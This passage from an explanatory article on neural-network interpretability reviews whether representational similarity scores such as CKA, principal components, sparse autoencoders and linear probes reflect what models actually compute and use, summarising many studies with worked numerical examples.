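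In another comparison, CKA was high between the early layers of three networks: one trained to classify photographs, one that had memorised random labels for them, and one untrained. But the filters in these layers looked very different, and probes showed that the features were not equally useful. A high score between two trained models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what untrained models would score.

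Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, and they point out that many applications may never involve such transformations. They recommend using several measures, particularly when nobody knows how a model was produced.

### Comparisons with real outputs

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark of similarity scores introduced earlier, compares scores with the outputs of complete classifiers rather than relying only on probes. It evaluates 24 scores on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests make this comparison with outputs. The other four check whether a score can distinguish models or layers that should differ by design, such as models trained with different amounts of label noise.

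No measure did well throughout. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's nearest neighbours in two representations, ranked first for vision models.

How well the measures tracked behaviour also depended on which aspect of the outputs the researchers compared. For BERT models trained on film reviews, dissimilarity under CKA had a correlation of −0.06 with the gap in accuracy, a coarse test, but 0.48 with the difference in output probabilities. Dissimilarity under PWCCA had correlations of about −0.3 with both, so the pairs it rated as more alike tended to differ more in their outputs.

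One test added a shortcut to the training data, an artificial feature that revealed the correct label for some of the examples. CKA perfectly separated image classifiers that had learned to rely on the shortcut to different degrees, but it scored only 0.38 out of 1 for BERT. A developer using CKA to check whether two language models relied on the same evidence could easily miss such a difference.

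More recent work suggests that comparing single layers may be part of the problem. *From Layers to Networks* introduces AD-CKA, which combines several layers of each model before comparing the two models. It turns each layer's similarity matrix into a matrix of probabilities for a random walk among the inputs, where steps between inputs with similar activations are more likely. It then multiplies these matrices together, so that two inputs count as close if a chain of likely steps through successive layers connects them. Finally, it applies CKA to the two models' products.

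| Models and comparison | CKA | Procrustes | AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2, accuracy | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| BERT, output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| SmolLM2, output probabilities | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| ResNet101, accuracy | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| VGG11, accuracy | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| VGG19, accuracy | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

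The first two models in this table process text, and the rest classify photographs. A related measure that replaces CKA with distance correlation reached 0.74 for SmolLM2's output probabilities, the highest value in the comparison. AD-CKA also did better on the hardest of Ding and colleagues' tests, raising the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers.

These improvements for language models are real, but they come with two cautions. Each entry uses 45 pairs drawn from only ten models. Even if the pairs were independent, correlations arising by chance would have a standard error of about 0.15. The best layers also depended on the test, with layers spread through the network working best for accuracy and the deepest layers for output probabilities. If the researchers chose the layers using the same pairs they report results on, some of the gain would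 come from that selection.

### The same score with different neurons or answers

A controlled experiment can hold CKA constant and look for other differences between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a term to the training objective that made neurons with the same preferred digit respond alike. Neurons in these networks were more specialised than those in the ordinary networks, which responded in graded ways to several digits.

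With 20 networks of each kind, both groups had an average CKA of 0.976 with the ordinary networks and an accuracy of about 98.5%. The Procrustes scores did not differ significantly either. But on heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks classified 31.8% correctly and the specialists 28.2%. The specialists' outputs also depended on more separate sets of neurons for each digit.

Bertram and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to read a table of activations. CKA treats each input as a point and measures how the inputs lie relative to one another. The other way treats each neuron as a point, with its responses to the inputs as coordinates, and shows whether the neurons form separate groups. A similarity score based on this second view fell from 0.958 for ordinary networks to 0.502 for the specialists. The experiment is good evidence that CKA can miss a change in internal organisation,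 but weaker evidence of a difference in behaviour, since accuracy on clear digits was about the same and the gap on blurred ones was 3.6 percentage points.

Their recordings from the visual cortex of mice provide a stronger example. When they chose small groups of neurons that covered only part of the range of responses, the correlation-based similarity scores stayed near their maximum. But in one dataset, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 0.80 with a broad sample of neurons to 0.20 with a narrow one.

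Large language models can have high CKA and still give different answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They computed CKA between the middle layers of all 91 pairs of models, separately for problems the two models answered the same way and problems they answered differently. The average CKA was 0.906 when the answers matched and 0.951 when they differed. It was highest, at 0.959, when both models were wrong.

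Difficulty had a similar effect. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are fewer ways to solve an arithmetic problem correctly, so successful models have to work alike. For the other subjects, they propose that attention spreads more evenly over the text of hard problems, which would make activations differ less between models. The evidence for this is a correlation in six models.

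A simpler explanation for high CKA alongside different answers is that most of the variance at these layers reflects the problem's topic and wording, while the choice of answer depends on directions with much less variance, as in the smaller example of f₁ and f₂. Some of the difference between 0.906 and 0.951 could also come from sample size, since CKA tends to be higher when there are few inputs relative to the number of neurons, and the number of disagreements varied from pair to pair.

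Usama and Chang also report that CKA was 0.875 in layers before the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode inputs alike and then process them differently. The size of this drop is uncertain because another analysis in the paper gives 0.917 for deep layers. Their comparison with untrained models is more informative. Average CKA was 0.864 for randomly initialised models and 0.612 after training, so much of the similarity between language models may come from their shared architecture.

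### When similarity follows behaviour

CKA has been more successful for comparing a model with itself. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compares activations with and without a system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a user's message, across 17 models and 20 prompts. For each model, Usama and Chang calculated the share of layers in which a prompt reduced CKA below 0.95, and measured how much the wording of the model's replies varied between prompts.

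Models with more affected layers produced more varied replies (Spearman correlation 0.761). Some prompts dictated a format, which could change the activations and the wording without much change in substance. Excluding these prompts reduced the correlation to 0.645. The researchers then took activations from a run without a prompt and substituted them into a run with one. In 16 of the 17 models, the output changed more when they did this at the five layers where CKA had fallen most than at the five where it had fallen least.

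Both sides of each comparison used the same readout, which removes one of the main reasons geometry and behaviour diverge. But a correlation across 17 models does not show that CKA can predict the effect of a particular prompt. Safety prompts affected only 7.3% of layers on average, compared with 50.3% for prompts that assigned a character. Usama and Chang infer that models encode safety instructions without acting on them deeply. CKA cannot establish this, because if a prompt added the same vector to every token's activation, subtracting the mean would remove it and CKA would remain exactly 1, whatever happened to the output. This matters especially for safety prompts because, as Usama and Chang note, earlier research found that a single direction governs refusal.

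Usama and Chang also found that, across layers, the pattern of CKA values for restrictive safety prompts had a correlation of 0.997 with the pattern for a prompt that told the model it had no restrictions. They take this to mean that the two instructions engage nearly identical pathways. But CKA measures how much the arrangement of activations changes, not the direction of the change, so two instructions could push a model in opposite directions and still give the same pattern.

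Similarity between different models' representations can also help predict how the models behave together. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* covers all 276 pairings of 23 language models, including each model with itself, in four cooperative games and four creative tasks. The researchers measured CKA on separate, general text, so the score could not simply reflect what happened in the games. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. The predicted number of correct guesses was 66.2% higher for the most similar pairs than for the least similar. When two models brainstormed together and then wrote haiku, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct poems.

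Models that make the same choices might cooperate better for that reason alone. To test this, the researchers controlled for the difference between the partners' choices in three of the games. CKA still predicted the outcome in a game about contributing to a shared fund and one about dividing a dollar. In the third, where players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the difference in choices predicted the score but CKA did not. CKA also remained a significant predictor after they controlled for model family, size and tokeniser (the method of splitting text into tokens).

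The relationship was strongest in the first third of the layers, which the researchers attribute to a shared grounding in words and meanings. Such grounding could plausibly help two models use each other's hints. Overlap in training data could also produce both similar activations and better cooperation, but the study could not measure that overlap. The correlation may be useful for choosing which models to pair, whatever its cause, but making two models' activations more alike would not necessarily improve their cooperation.

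### Refitted and original readouts

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity, but not the reverse. Any apparent conflict with the mixed results above comes from how the paper defines functional similarity.

Their theory concerns the information that a predictor of limited power can extract. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information that a representation Z provides about a label Y is

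I(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H(Y) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing Z, and H(Y | Z) is the lowest it can achieve with Z. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if, given either one, the other adds no usable information about the label. They are representationally similar if each can reconstruct the other using maps from the chosen family.

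The theorem holds because if a map s converts representation A into representation B without loss, and g is a readout for B, then applying s and then g is a readout for A with exactly the same outputs. This works for any task, provided that the family V includes the combined readout. The reverse fails because a task may need only part of the information. For example, two networks might both distinguish cats from dogs, while one also preserves the colour of the background and the other preserves the animal's position.

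Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image classifiers, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which means training a small map from one model's layer to another's and running the second model's readout on the result. They divided the stitched model's accuracy by the second model's own accuracy, repeated this in the other direction and took the lower ratio. Using both directions matters because an early layer can often replace a later one that has discarded information, but not the other way round.

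As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95. Many pairs with low representational similarity also had ratios above 0.95, as the theorem allows. Among the fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the researchers' own measure of similarity under rotation and rescaling (R² = 0.937). The study did not include transformers or language models.

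The theorem requires perfect similarity, and no lower value gives the same guarantee for every task. Scaling f₁ by 30 instead of 3 would raise CKA after deleting f₂ to 0.9999994, but half the classifications would still be wrong. High scores did go with functional similarity for the image classifiers and tasks in the experiments, but this might not hold where the output depends on a direction with very little variance.

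The theorem lets us choose a new readout, so even perfect similarity doesn't determine the model's own outputs, as with Braun and colleagues' linear networks. In the original example, the readout returned class A when the second neuron was positive. The table compares that readout with the best new one after four changes to the activations.

| Change | CKA with the original | Accuracy of the original readout | Accuracy of a refitted readout |
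|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of f₂ | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Add 5 to the second neuron | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Delete f₂ | 0.994 | 50% | 50% |
| Delete f₁ | 0.110 | 100% | 100% |

After the sign reversal, the activations contain the same information in the same arrangement, but every output is wrong. Stitching would hide this, because the trained map could reverse the sign again.

The appropriate test depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to build a new classifier on either of two models can fit a readout to each, so the theorem applies. To find out whether two finished models will give the same answers, the researcher needs to use the models' existing readouts. Training usually makes a readout work well with its own layer on familiar inputs, so the two tests should often agree there. They can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, where training did not force the readout to make good use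 of the available information.

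## Are the strongest patterns in the activations the ones the model relies on?

Researchers also use geometry to study one network at a time, often starting with the first few principal components, which are easier to plot and interpret than thousands of neurons. This treats variance as a proxy for importance, but a readout can make up for a small variance with a large weight, as the earlier examples of stretched activations showed. A direction with a tenth of another's variance has the same effect on a linear readout's output if its weight is √10 (about 3.2) times as large.

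### Variance bias in learned features

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether ordinary training creates such imbalances. They trained small networks to compute two features of the same 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. A linear readout from the last hidden layer produced a separate output for each feature, and the networks learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

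The researchers measured a feature's share of the variance by using linear regression to predict the layer's activations from the feature's value. *Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

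Learning order explained part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. The rest of the gap arose because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which leave different patterns in the activations. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". In networks that had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared when they counted the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant inputs.

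A feature present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less of the variance in the activations than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers that gave a sequence of answers, features that came earlier in the sequence generally accounted for more of the variance just before the output.

Image classifiers with residual connections were an exception, because they represented shape more strongly than colour even though they learned colour faster. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, were another exception and developed a slight bias towards the hard feature. These exceptions make it difficult to correct for the bias in a network whose features nobody knows in advance.

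The network used the hard, low-variance feature to produce its answers. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This reversed the network's answers about that feature on every test input, and only extremely large changes also affected its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as we would expect if the readout gave it more weight.

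The variance did matter for later learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the networks' activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature. A feature's variance can therefore help predict what a network will learn next, even when it is a poor measure of what the network already computes.

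### Distorted analyses

In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature. Nothing in the plot suggested that the network computed anything else. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature appeared in even later components.

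Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has the same weakness as CKA. It measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each of two systems, then correlates the two sets of distances, so a feature with little variance barely affects the score.

In the experiments, networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one. Networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard features. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

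Regression can mislead neuroscientists who use a model's activations to predict brain recordings. They often judge the model against a noise ceiling, which they estimate from how well one person's recordings predict another's. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two brains might compute a hard feature in incompatible ways, so that neither predicts the other's version of it. A model with only the easy features could then reach the ceiling without being able to do the task.

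They also describe a case in which the activations have no recognisable pattern at all. Homomorphic encryption is a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. A simplified scheme encrypts a bit m, which is 0 or 1, as

c = m + 2r + pq,

where p is a secret odd number, q is random and r is a small random number. To decrypt c, divide it by p and check whether the remainder is odd. If p is 101, then 712 and 1,215 both encrypt 1, because their remainders are 5 and 3. Their sum, 1,927, has a remainder of 8 and so encrypts 0. Their product, 865,080, has a remainder of 15 and so encrypts 1. Addition has computed "exactly one of the two", and multiplication has computed "both".

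Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can perform any such calculation on encrypted data. The numbers at each step depend mostly on the random choices made during encryption, so their distances and clusters are no useful guide to the calculation. Lampinen and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment and do not suggest that trained networks encrypt their activations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar constraints may lead brains and networks to use simpler formats. Still, the example shows that a lack of visible structure does not imply a lack of computation.

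### Sparse autoencoders and massive activations

SAEs are trained to reduce squared reconstruction error, which gives more weight to directions with more variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore warned in 2024 that SAEs might neglect weak features that are important to the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme version of the problem.

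Language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early blocks. Normalisation then turns them into nearly the same vector whatever the prompt, which gives some attention heads a fixed target. The model relies on this signal, but it carries little information about the text.

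In the middle layers of ten language models, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The SAEs reconstructed this component almost perfectly. If w₁ is its share of the variance, then

unexplained share of the total ≈ (1 − w₁) × unexplained share of the rest.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w₁ was about 0.0011. The SAEs left 33% of this remaining variance unexplained, but that was only 0.04% of the total, so the standard score was 99.96%.

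The problem also affected attempts to find the most important features. Researchers often rank an SAE's features by how much the model's predictions worsen when they delete each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained from another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan explain that an SAE can build the first component out of several features whose other parts cancel out. Deleting one of them leaves the others' parts uncancelled, which worsens the predictions even if the model doesn't use that feature. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature outside the first component caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by deleting the whole feature.

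Their remedy is to subtract the first component before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred between seeds rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The two Gemma models, whose first components held 70% and 78% of the variance, did not have the problem. This removes one dominant direction, but the SAE still favours the high-variance directions among those that remain.

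The sparsity penalty can add a second bias. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that the penalty favours simple cues, such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning, over behaviour spread across many directions. A common penalty shrinks each coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to 0. If the amount is 0.2, a signal of length 1 along one feature keeps a coefficient of 0.8. A signal of the same length spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features has coefficients of 0.1, which all become 0, so the signal disappears. The paper's theorem covers an idealised version of this calculation and does not model the training of a real SAE.

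### Text length and pooled cosine similarity

A strong pattern can also come from how researchers summarise activations. To compare two texts, they often average each text's activations over its tokens and take the cosine of the two averages. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) shows that this score depends on the lengths of the texts.

In many language models, all activations at a layer share a large common component μ. Suppose each token's activation is μ plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Averaging leaves μ unchanged but shrinks the noise, so longer texts have averages closer to μ and therefore to one another. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

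1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖².

With 4,096 dimensions, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10, two texts of 100 tokens have an expected cosine of 0.71. Shortening one text to 30 tokens lowers the expected cosine to 0.55. The tokens are random vectors, so the drop comes from the change in length rather than any difference in meaning.

Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on CodeLlama-7B, a model for writing code, using 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier research had suggested that such models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. For each problem, they calculated how much closer the other languages were to Python than to each other. They regressed this difference on the ratio between the lengths of the shortest and longest solutions, along with two other possible explanations. With pooled cosine, the standardised coefficient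 for the length ratio was +0.86, and the regression explained 72% of the variance. With CKA, the coefficient was −0.37 and the regression explained 13%. Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python looks like a hub under one measure and an outlier under the other.

The experiment gives good reason to distrust pooled cosine when lengths vary, but the explanation of Python's scores is less convincing. Mitra and Kumar say that Python's similarity scores were inflated because its solutions had the fewest tokens, but their formula implies that shorter texts should have lower cosines. The formula can explain why Python seemed closer on problems where the lengths were more equal, but not why it would seem closer than the other languages overall.

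The CKA scores also used only tokens that appeared in both texts, so the two analyses differed in their data as well as their measure. A cleaner test would keep cosine and average the same number of tokens from each text, which is one of the controls Mitra and Kumar recommend. Dominant directions can also affect CKA. It averaged 0.9997 between English and French sentences in Mistral-7B, and one massive activation at the start of both texts could alone produce a score that high.

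### When variance is informative

High variance often indicates something useful. Lampinen and colleagues stress that the easy feature did affect their networks' outputs. They also argue that ignoring variance would create another large bias, because many weak components are noise. A linear readout with two outputs can respond to at most two independent directions, so nearly all directions in their hidden layer had no effect on behaviour.

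Results from larger models also support a link between a pattern's strength and the model's reliance on it. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed principal components from certain layers of a chat model. Removing the first mainly changed the format of the model's answers. The second and third helped it draw conclusions from its reasoning, and the rest of the top ten had little influence. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) looked for SAE features whose deletion had effects that recurred in all the other seeds. In all five SAEs for one image model and four for another, these features reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of features of the same size.

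GPT-2 relies on more than the strongest patterns in its activations. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the top eight principal components of the activations in GPT-2's middle blocks. These held about 95% of the variance, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But Salfati also reports roughly equal sensitivity in every direction, which would make the high-variance directions the most important. The experiment shows that the discarded directions matter collectively, but not that the top eight are unimportant.

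*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) tested how much GPT-2's output depends on the directions in which its activations vary most. In the final layer, two directions accounted for 90% of the variance in the activations. Quemy pushed activations by the same distance along different directions and measured the change in the next-token probabilities in nats, where 0 means no change. The average change was 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the output was most sensitive.

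Pushing activations by equal amounts along different directions measures the model's sensitivity but doesn't account for how much the activations normally vary, so a second test is needed. Quemy replaced the activations' values along the top two directions with their averages, and the predictions did not get worse. Keeping the averages was essential, because setting massive activations to 0 had been found in earlier research to ruin a model's performance, apparently by also removing a constant that the model relies on.

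The results differed in Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the variance in the final layer was more spread out. When Quemy kept the 32 directions with the most variance, perplexity was 276 for Pythia and 183 for Qwen. Keeping the 32 with the largest effect on the output scores gave 285 and 189. Variance was as good a guide as the effect on the output scores, although 32 directions were far too few to preserve either model's normal performance.

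Together, the two tests can separate a weak feature that the model uses from noise. Replacing a low-variance direction's value with its average should leave the output unchanged if the direction is noise. If the model uses the direction, the output should change on inputs where the feature matters, so the test has to include those inputs. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of patterns that account for less than a tenth of the activity inside its Claude models. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identifies them by their average effect on present and future outputs instead of by variance. When the researchers deleted the most active of these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Testing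 only fluency and sentiment would not have shown that the patterns were important.

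## If a probe can read a property, does the model use it?

Instead of starting from the strongest patterns, a researcher can search the activations for one particular property, however little variance it has. The usual tool is a linear probe. To find out whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, we would run the model on many labelled statements and record the activation h at one layer and one token position for each. We would then choose a vector w and a number b so that

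p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The standard method minimises the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), often with a penalty on ‖w‖², and leaves the language model's own weights alone. We would then measure accuracy on statements that played no part in the fitting.

The vector w is at right angles to the flat boundary between the two predicted classes. An activation h is at distance (w · h + b) / ‖w‖ from that boundary, where the sign shows which side it is on. The probe's prediction changes fastest when the activation moves along w and doesn't change when it moves at right angles to w.

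Researchers have used high probe accuracy to support three claims: that the property is present in the activations, that the network encodes it in the direction w, and that the model uses it to produce its output. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. A probe for gender would succeed whether or not the decision depended on gender.

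### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well even when the activations don't encode the property, because it can learn the task itself. Suppose we want to know whether activations encode parts of speech. If the activations identify each word, a powerful enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, even if the activations contain no grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the second probe can only succeed by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language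 model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help, but making the hidden layer much smaller did. Layers could also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

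*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using the control task as one. In the control task, a word such as "love" always has the same label, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label, so the control task may be a poor match for the real one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer when the probe needs a complicated rule or a lot of data, so its length measures how hard the property is to extract.

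Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever shortcut they suspect the probe is taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position.

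The study scores its probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example receives a higher score than a random negative one. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the control for position, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected something besides position. A control task can support the claim that a property is present, but it cannot show where the network encodes the property or whether the model uses it.

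### The direction of the weight vector

A probe's weights are chosen to predict a property as well as possible, and cancelling noise often improves prediction. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (s + 2n, n), where s is 1 or −1 depending on the property and n is unrelated noise. The weights (1, −2) recover s exactly, since (s + 2n) − 2n = s. The second neuron's weight is twice as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second neuron contains no information about the property. The two classes differ on average only in the first neuron, and the probe's weight vector is about 63 degrees away from that direction.

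*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls w a filter, and it uses the term pattern for the direction in which the activations change with the property. In a two-dimensional simulation with a known true direction, the filter moved away from that direction as the researchers rotated the noise, while the pattern stayed on it. The difference between the class averages gives the pattern directly. Multiplying w by the covariance matrix of the activations also gives the pattern, and in the example this turns (1, −2) back into a multiple of (1, 0). *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the same correction to brain recordings because a decoder can put weight on sources that have no relevant signal.

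The correction finds where the property appears in the activations, but not which part of the activation the model uses. Suppose a layer computes two features, a and b, each either 1 or −1, that are equal on every input in the data, and the network outputs a. A probe that reads only b predicts the output perfectly, but setting b to 0 does not change the output. A control task would not reveal this problem, because b does carry the information.

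If a probe can use two features that always have equal values, all weights with the same sum give the same predictions. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) are equally accurate, but their squared lengths are 4, 4 and 2, so a penalty on length favours (1, 1). If the model's output depends only on the first feature, its direction is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the probe's direction (cosine 1/√2). With 100 equal features, of which the output uses one, the angle would be about 84 degrees (cosine 0.1).

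If b were three times as large as a and the output stayed the same, the minimum-norm probe would turn further towards b, to 72 degrees from the direction the model uses. Lampinen and colleagues' classifiers leaned towards high-variance features in much the same way. The pattern doesn't identify the direction the model uses either. When the features are the same size, the class averages also differ along (1, 1), because both features change with the property.

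Now consider what happens if we remove the probe's direction from the activation, using

h′ = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w.

Removing the component along w = (1, 1) turns every activation (a, a) into (0, 0), so the output is lost. We could correctly conclude that something along w matters, but the network ignores one of the two features that make up w. To discover this, we need inputs on which a and b differ, or an intervention that changes only one of them.

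Real probes show the same dependence on the penalty. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined logistic probes for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and listed the 30 SAE features that each probe weighted most heavily. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty strength, but the lists changed. Of the 30 features listed for a probe with no penalty, about 23 remained under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one, and only 4 under the strongest. A list of "the features the probe relies on" would therefore mostly reflect the penalty strength the analyst chose.

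*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) studies how language models work out the time between two calendar dates. It reports that the direction a probe found was completely separate from the one the model used. The probe recovered the day of the year from one layer almost perfectly, but ablating its direction had no effect on the answers. The researchers then searched the same layer for a subspace that affected the output, and ablating the four dimensions they found made performance collapse. The angle between the two subspaces was no smaller than between two random ones. The layer evidently held the date in more than one form, and the probe's accuracy did not show which form the model used.

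### Decodable but unused, and used but hard to decode

A transformer processes many tokens at once, so information can also be present at one token while the model uses another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied this in a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and treats each as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses CLS to produce its answer. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count 1 to 10 black shapes on a grid, until it made no errors.

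They patched activations between pairs of images, such as one with two objects and one with an object removed. If copying a token's activation at a given layer changed the model's answer to match the source image, that token had a causal effect at that layer. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from three kinds of token: patches containing an object, empty patches and CLS.

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy | Effect of patching |
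|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Low but rising | Changes the count |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | Above 90% | Changes the count |

The middle-layer result for object tokens is surprising because the patched object was present in both images. Copying its activation from the two-object image into the one-object image raised the answer from 1 to 2, so the token must have carried some information about the rest of the image. Huang and Chang suggest that attention collects the count from the object tokens in the middle layers and has moved it to CLS by the end of the network. They confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of images.

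Of the two mismatches for object tokens, the one at the very end is stronger evidence. Patching there has no effect because nothing after the last layer passes information from object tokens to the classifier. The count is still decodable there, so this is a clear case of information that the model doesn't use. The low probe accuracy in the middle layers is harder to interpret, because the probe had to choose among ten counts, while the patch only had to move the answer from one count to the next. In a test with three objects, patching one object's activation into an image of that object alone raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The token probably carried a rough sign that there were more objects, which is enough to change an answer but not to decode an exact count.

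In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), a task where they could compute every relevant quantity exactly. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to know which unclosed bracket was opened most recently. Linear probes could recover the distance between brackets and the depth of nesting, with a correlation of about 0.67 for depth on the harder versions of the task.

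Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on these harder versions, and removing a few distance directions had almost no effect. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the attention link from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. So the model found its answer by looking up one earlier token.

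Depth and distance may still have played some part. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the quantities used to compute attention, they found that the decoded directions helped determine where the model attended. The ablations therefore show only that the final prediction did not need those directions at the place where the researchers removed them.

### Perfect accuracy at every layer

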